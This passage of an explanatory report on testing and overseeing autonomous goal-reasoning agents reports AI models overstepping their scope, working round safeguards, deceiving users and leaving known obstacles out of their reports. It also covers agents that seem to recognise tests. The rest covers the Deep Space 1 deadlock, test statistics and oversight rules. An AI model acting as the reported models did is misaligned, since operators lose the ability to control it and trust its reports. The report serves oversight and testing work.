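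OpenAI paused access to the model. It then built new tests from these failures, gave users a better view of long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the run. Checking actions one at a time can miss an unacceptable result produced by individually acceptable actions. Suppose an agent sends one survey vehicle to recharge, lends the other to a rescue crew and postpones the next status report. The operator might have permitted each action, but together they leave the airport unsurveyed without the operator knowing.

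When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. In one of these, an agent connected to other machines without a good reason. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored access, but that claim covers only a limited deployment. It didn't publish the number of cases or false alarms. The same summer, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

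In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes carried out tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. These faults make each other worse, because the operator relies on the agent's reports to learn when it has exceeded its scope. The system card for the earlier model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), lists separate tests for obeying restrictions and for deceiving users, which is sensible because a model could pass one and fail the other.

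Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that developers have to balance staying within scope against "laziness", in which a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. This suggests that training a model to persist can also make it more likely to overstep, though OpenAI didn't publish results showing how closely the two are linked.

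Later releases had mixed results. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from October, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and disclose obstacles. By November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But in OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, though the two were similar on most other alignment tests.

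The clearest warning for an operator is an agent trying different ways to do something the system has already blocked. A single blocked action may be a mistake, so software should group blocked attempts by what they would have achieved and pause the agent after the second or third in a group. Enforced permissions are still necessary, but each new attempt gives the agent another chance to find a fault in them.

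### Misunderstanding, over-eagerness or another goal

The same overstep can have several causes. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions, it may have pursued the right goal too eagerly, or it may have been working towards a goal that nobody gave it. A single transcript often fits more than one of these. Developers can learn more by changing one thing at a time and running the task again:

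| Change | Misunderstanding | Over-eagerness | Another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limit clearly and remove conflicting instructions | The overstep usually stops | It may continue | It may continue |
| Make the task easy to finish within the limit | It may continue | It usually stops | It may continue |
| Assign an unrelated task | It depends on the new wording | Any overstep serves the new task | The agent still works towards the old result |

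These are only predictions. An agent with a goal of its own might hide it during a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than its predecessor did.

Saebo and colleagues compared how often agents broke a rule favouring security and a rule favouring convenience. Agents that broke rules only through carelessness should break both about equally often. Most agents broke one more often than the other, which suggests a preference. The researchers also had another model look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. Without any pressure, two of the agents increasingly broke the convenience rule, but this second check didn't find matching plans, so they may simply have failed to follow the instruction.

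In OpenAI's first case, the conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to publish its results, but not why it spent an hour getting past a restriction. That looks more like over-eagerness. The second case is harder to attribute to misunderstanding, because the model wrote that it was trying to get round the safeguard. Obtaining the solutions would still have served the assigned task, so a separate goal isn't needed to explain what it did. The case of the agent that connected to other machines without a good reason is more ambiguous. The agent may have been looking for a missing resource, and rerunning the task with that resource available would help show whether it was.

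GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to go ahead without permission could also come from over-eagerness. Its false reports are more worrying, though a model could learn to hide obstacles just because training rewarded reports that looked successful. To tell this apart from a hidden goal, developers would need to know whether the omissions mostly made the work look complete or consistently protected some other result.

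The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding. An over-eager agent needs firm limits and training that rewards it for stopping to ask. If the evidence suggests that the agent has a goal nobody gave it, neither remedy is enough, and the developer should withdraw the model until it finds where the goal came from.

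## How to test such a system and judge it fit for use

A survey team that performs well in demonstrations may still have faults that appear only when a message arrives at the wrong moment. NASA found such a fault in May 1999, after its Remote Agent software took control of Deep Space 1, a probe about 120 million kilometres from Earth. NASA researchers published both the test record and the flight results, so the case shows how a carefully tested system can still fail.

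### The Remote Agent in flight

Ground staff gave the Remote Agent goals instead of a timed list of commands. Its two goals for the flight were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive program carried it out, and a third program diagnosed faults. The software could reject a low-priority goal that it couldn't achieve, but it didn't create new missions, so it had less freedom than the survey vehicles.

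Soon after the start, a ground display showed the planner abandoning partial plans far more often than it had in a rehearsal the day before, though conditions were supposed to be identical. The team later found that the probe's file of asteroid targets differed from the copy on the ground. The planner had therefore been solving a slightly different problem, but it still found a valid plan.

At about seven the next morning, staff noticed that the Remote Agent software hadn't switched off the ion engine when they expected. Telemetry showed that the software was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The probe was in no danger, so staff didn't restart anything. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), they first sent commands to learn more about the software's state, and some of the replies helped them find the fault. They ended the experiment that afternoon.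 A back-up command, which the software had issued when it started the engine, then switched the engine off.

The fault was a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other. One part of the executive checked for a new event, found none and went to sleep until the next one. An event had arrived between the check and the sleep, so the first part missed it. The other part was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping part could send. Programmers can prevent this by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

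The team wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it needed more testing. Instead, the team spent about ten hours overnight building and testing a six-hour scenario that covered the remaining objectives and was unlikely to trigger the fault. It also prepared a procedure in case the deadlock recurred. During the second flight, the software missed a message about the engine and had a wrong record of the engine's state, though this did no harm.

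JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits the software with providing all the clues to its own fault. This overstates the software's role, since people had designed the telemetry, asked the further questions and interpreted the answers. The experiment met all its objectives, but these were to demonstrate what the software could do and didn't include measuring a failure rate. Software faults affected both flights.

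### Why the tests missed the fault

The team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without a deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that such a fault depends on the exact order in which tasks run. Testers don't control that order, and it varies with the operating system and whatever else is running.

A model checker avoids this problem by examining every possible order of steps in a simplified model of the program. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues used one on part of the executive and found five errors. One error had the same form as the later deadlock but was in a different part of the code. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. The team didn't check the code that failed in flight, because programmers wrote it after the study ended.

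After the flight, the same research group tried to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, others built a model from them, and within a weekend the model checker had found the deadlock. But the group already knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would find an unknown fault in a large program.

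The planner's tests had different gaps. Testers assumed that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. They also tested conditions in pairs, but one failure occurred only when three particular conditions combined. Later, Bernard and colleagues identified 25 moments at which a small delay would change the form of the plan. They tested 88 of the 172,800 possible starting times, choosing times at, near or between those moments, and found two more faults. Testers of the survey team could do the same around the last junction before the office building, or around the battery level at which recharging takes priority over the survey.

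### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 1 − 0.887 = 0.113, or about 11 per cent, for 25 trials, and 1 − 0.607 = 0.393, or about 39 per cent, for six.

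| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Aha's underwater vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six sea trials. Six successes at sea are still compatible with a failure rate of more than a third. Only three of the sea trials required the vehicle to retreat, so the upper bound on the failure rate for that response is 63 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but there were too few sea trials to show it.

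One failure in 25 trials would raise the bound from 11 to about 18 per cent. Testers should also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the record looks good will make the system appear more reliable than it is.

This method cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Sifakis gives a rate of one failure per 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks. Testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate, which would take a fleet of 200 vehicles running day and night about 171 years.

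The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the Remote Agent's ground runs had matched flight conditions, 3,000 clean runs would have put the bound at 0.1 per cent, yet the deadlock occurred on the first day in space. A difference in timing between ground and flight is a more likely explanation than very bad luck. Surveying one dry airport 25 times in daylight provides little evidence of how the vehicle will perform at a wet one at night. The 25 surveys may not count as independent trials if the vehicle drives almost the same route each time.

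### A test procedure

Testers can start with cheap tests of single components and finish with expensive trials of the whole system and its operators. The procedure below draws on the Remote Agent team's methods and the failures described in earlier sections.

Testers give each component inputs with known right answers. They run the discrepancy detector on recordings with and without real deviations and count its misses and false alarms. They test the explanation generator on data from a vehicle stuck in mud and from one with a failed positioning receiver. A model checker can examine the code that passes messages between components.

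The Remote Agent team ran hundreds of such tests on ordinary computers, some of which could simulate hours of flight in minutes. It managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the test rigs closest to the real probe. It kept those rigs mainly for testing the expected mission and safety. This division is sensible for testing a plan's logic, but a fast simulator can hide a timing fault.

The testers then run the same scenarios with one component removed at a time, such as the explanation step or the commitment threshold. One version should keep the operator's goal whatever happens, and another should stop and ask the operator. If the full system does no better than these two, the operator gains nothing from letting it change goals.

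**Tests should include injected surprises.** The Remote Agent team couldn't rely on real faults occurring during the flight, so it fed the software false readings that matched four kinds of failure. One simulated a failed sensor on a working device, and the software correctly identified the sensor as the problem. The survey team's list of surprises might include debris, smoke, a stuck fuel gauge and warm boilers that look like survivors. It should also include harmless surprises that call for no new goal, combinations of three or more faults, and some scenarios the developers haven't seen.

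**Testers should send goal updates at every stage.** Each cell in the earlier table of goal updates is a test. Testers should also send updates just as a goal passes from one stage to the next, because a Mission Manager could miss an order the way the Remote Agent's executive missed an event. They should send some updates twice and some in the wrong order. Aha notes that some goals may not be interruptible, and for those, testers should check whether the system tells the operator that her order has to wait. They should send a language-model agent one order to stop while it is running a long command, and another just after the software has summarised its conversation.

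Testers cut the communications link between the operator and the vehicle for ten seconds, for ten minutes and for the rest of the mission. They also cut it in one direction at a time, so that the vehicle receives orders but the operator receives no reports, or the reverse. The hardest moment may come when the link returns. The vehicle should report any goal it changed during the outage and check that queued orders still apply before carrying them out.

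Test participants should be the people who will operate the system, with their usual workload and no warning of when something will go wrong. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so sessions need to be long enough for boredom and habit to set in. Some sessions should end with the goal-reasoning software failing, forcing the operator to take over. If one person will supervise a fleet, at least one trial should have every vehicle request help in the same minute.

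When an autonomous system is tested outside a simulator, a separate system must be able to stop it. On Deep Space 1, ground staff or the probe's ordinary fault protection could disable the Remote Agent with a single command. The Remote Agent was set to respond to a fault slightly sooner, so it had a chance to solve the problem before the fault protection took over.

### Measuring the operator and the machine together

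In a briefing for US defence evaluators, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues describe human-machine teaming as extensive interaction towards a collective goal, and offer a framework for the measures evaluators need. Scoring only the vehicle or only the mission would miss much of that interaction. For example, a survey mission may finish on time even though the operator spent an hour believing something false.

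In 2018 Molineaux and colleagues proposed human-agent teaming as a common problem on which researchers could compare goal-reasoning systems, with standard evaluation methods. The simplest team in their model has one human supervisor and one agent. The agent may formulate its own goals, but some come from the supervisor, so an evaluator has to judge how well it serves as a subordinate as well as which goals it achieves.

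Floyd and colleagues used this kind of team, with a simulated supervisor, in their grid-world experiment. This is a good way to compare programs, because every program faces the same supervisor. However, a simulated supervisor doesn't get tired or misread a map, so the method can't replace trials with people. Those trials need measures such as these:

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
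|---|---|---|
| Share of goal changes the operator endorses afterwards | Show her the evidence the system had and ask whether she would have made the change | Good changes that the system never made |
| Time to notice a change | Count from the change to her first correct remark or action | Changes she never noticed, unless testers count them separately |
| Time to regain control | Count from her command until the vehicle is doing what she ordered | Work left half finished elsewhere |
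| Commands lost or applied late | Compare the log of orders sent with the vehicle's log of orders applied | Orders applied on time but misunderstood |
| Share of bad proposals she rejects | Plant proposals that are known to be wrong | Habit, if bad proposals are so common that she expects them |
| Knowledge of current goals | Pause the trial and ask what each vehicle is trying to do | Whether she could take over |

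The operator should judge each goal change before she learns how it turned out, since a decision to attempt a rescue will look wiser than it was if the rescue happened to succeed. Testers also need to ask about the times the system kept its goal, because a vehicle that changes goals only in obvious cases could have every change approved and still drive past people who need help.

The mission determines how quickly the operator must notice a changed goal. In the earlier example, the vehicle changed its goal at 6:50 and reached the junction at 7:00, so she had ten minutes to reverse the change without losing time. If she noticed at 7:04, sent the order at 7:05 and the vehicle was back on its route at 7:12, she took 14 minutes to notice and, after sending the order, seven to regain control. If most other noticing times were short, the average could still be six minutes, which would hide this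 failure.

Suppose 20 operators each face three such changes and respond to all of them in time. An operator who responds in time once is likely to do so again, so the 60 responses are not independent. Counting each operator as one trial gives an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the share of operators who would miss at least one of the three changes. Treating the responses as 60 independent trials gives a less cautious bound of about 5 per cent on the failure rate per change.

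### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five things the overseer must be able to do under the article: understand and monitor the system, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

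These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in preparing technical standards among the reasons for changing the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

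- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include dispatching emergency services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

Many robots may never come directly under Article 14. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the new regulation moves machinery to Section B of Annex I, where the rules for each type of product govern its AI. A survey robot sold as machinery would therefore fall mainly under machinery law. Road vehicles and civil aircraft were already in that section, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Software that decides where to send ambulances could still be subject to Article 14.

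Article 14 doesn't mention systems that change their own goals. The duty to let people detect unexpected behaviour would probably cover an unannounced change, but nothing requires the system to report the old goal and the new one. The survey operator also needs more than the right to stop a system, because stopping the vehicle also stops the airport survey. Recital 73, which explains the article, is more relevant because it calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override.

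Proving compliance will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Operator trials could supply some of the evidence. For example, testers could plant bad proposals and measure the share that operators reject. That share is better evidence of whether operators over-rely on the system than a certificate showing that they attended a course on over-reliance.

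The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) covers autonomy in weapon systems, so it wouldn't apply to unarmed survey vehicles. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, as well as realistic testing and further testing after significant changes. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or seek further input from the operator. These limits restrict the effects of a goal change, but the directive has no separate rule for a system that replaces its assigned mission with another.

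ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification published in 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including observing a system's state, transferring control between the system and a person, the cost of that transfer, and ways of verifying that it works. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It is useful for designing the tests of noticing and of regaining control, but its scope doesn't specifically include changes of goal. A vehicle could hand over control perfectly whenever the operator asks, yet never tell her that it has left the airport. Developers should check for later editions of both documents before relying on them.

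### An acceptance checklist

Someone other than the developer should confirm each of these points before the system goes into use:

1. The trials covered the places, weather, workloads and communication faults expected in service, and the report lists any that they didn't cover.
2. The number of trials supports the failure rate that the developer claims. Trials of an earlier version don't count towards it unless the changes couldn't have affected the result.
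3. Each component passed its own tests, and a model checker or an equivalent method covered the code in which timing matters.
4. The system did better than versions that kept the original goal or stopped to ask.
5. The system applied every goal update or told the operator why it hadn't, at every stage of the lifecycle.
6. After each loss of communication, the system followed the agreed default and then reported what it had done.
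7. Operators noticed and reversed unwanted goal changes within the time that the mission allows.
8. Operators endorsed an agreed share of the goal changes and rejected an agreed share of the planted bad proposals. The organisation set both figures before the trials.
9. A separate control can stop the system when its goal-reasoning software has frozen.
10. An outsider can use the logs to reconstruct each goal change, including who or what caused it.
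11. The organisation has identified the laws and standards that apply, with their editions and dates.
12. A named person has approved the system for a stated use, and has listed the changes that require new tests, such as a different language model, sensor or type of mission.

If the system fails the tests of goal changes but passes the others, the organisation can still use it with goal changes switched off. For example, a vehicle that can't continue its survey would then stop and ask the operator.
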